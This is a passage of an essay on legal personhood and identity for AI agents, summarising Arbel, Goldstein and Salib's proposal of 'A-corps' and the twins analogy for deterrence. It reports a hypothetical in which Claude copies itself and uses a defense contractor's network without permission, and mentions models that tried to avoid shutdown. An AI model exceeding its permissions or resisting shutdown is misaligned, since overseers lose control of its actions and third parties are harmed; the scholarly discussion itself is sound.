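Courts have to settle the question. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks Claude to improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to approving the connection.

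Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that matter for the law. Thin identity links an AI's action to the human responsible for it, which is enough when that person could have prevented the harm. But a person who delegates a long task may be unable to foresee or check everything an agent does. Lawmakers might then try to deter the agent itself, for instance by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. That requires thick identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals.

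They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Suppose instead that both are satisfied as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. Both cases involve two bodies, and only the twins' goals differ.

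Whether shutdown threatens a model's goal also depends on which entity has the goal. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models have tried to avoid being shut down. If all copies of a model share a goal, ending one conversation doesn't threaten it, and preserving the weights may be reassuring. But Arbel and colleagues point out that the policy would miss its purpose if each conversation has its own goal, because preserving the weights does nothing for a conversation that ends.

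Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and its actions would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. An AI manager could give other AIs limited permission to act for it. Because the A-corp would hold the money and computing power its AIs need, those AIs would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like agents with coherent goals, whatever mixture of models and copies they contain.

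This is the strongest practical case for choosing a level to suit a purpose. A court can fine an A-corp without deciding whether Chalmers or Birch is right. The law also partly creates the unit, since its incentives are supposed to make a loose collection of AIs act as one. But the boundary cannot be arbitrary. If the law treats two agents with separate goals as one, or one agent as two, the penalties fail, as they do with the twins.

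The prediction that A-corps would become coherent is untested. It depends on the AIs caring about resources for long enough to protect them, and a corporation could also become very coherent in pursuit of a harmful goal. Deterrence also requires that a heavier penalty discourage an action at least as much as a lighter one. Ajayi and colleagues tested models on graded series of this kind, and many did not respond consistently to the steps. An A-corp would combine the decisions of many models, and the combined decisions could be more or less consistent than those of any one model. Arbel and colleagues have built a simulation that lets readers change the legal incentives and watch how language models respond.
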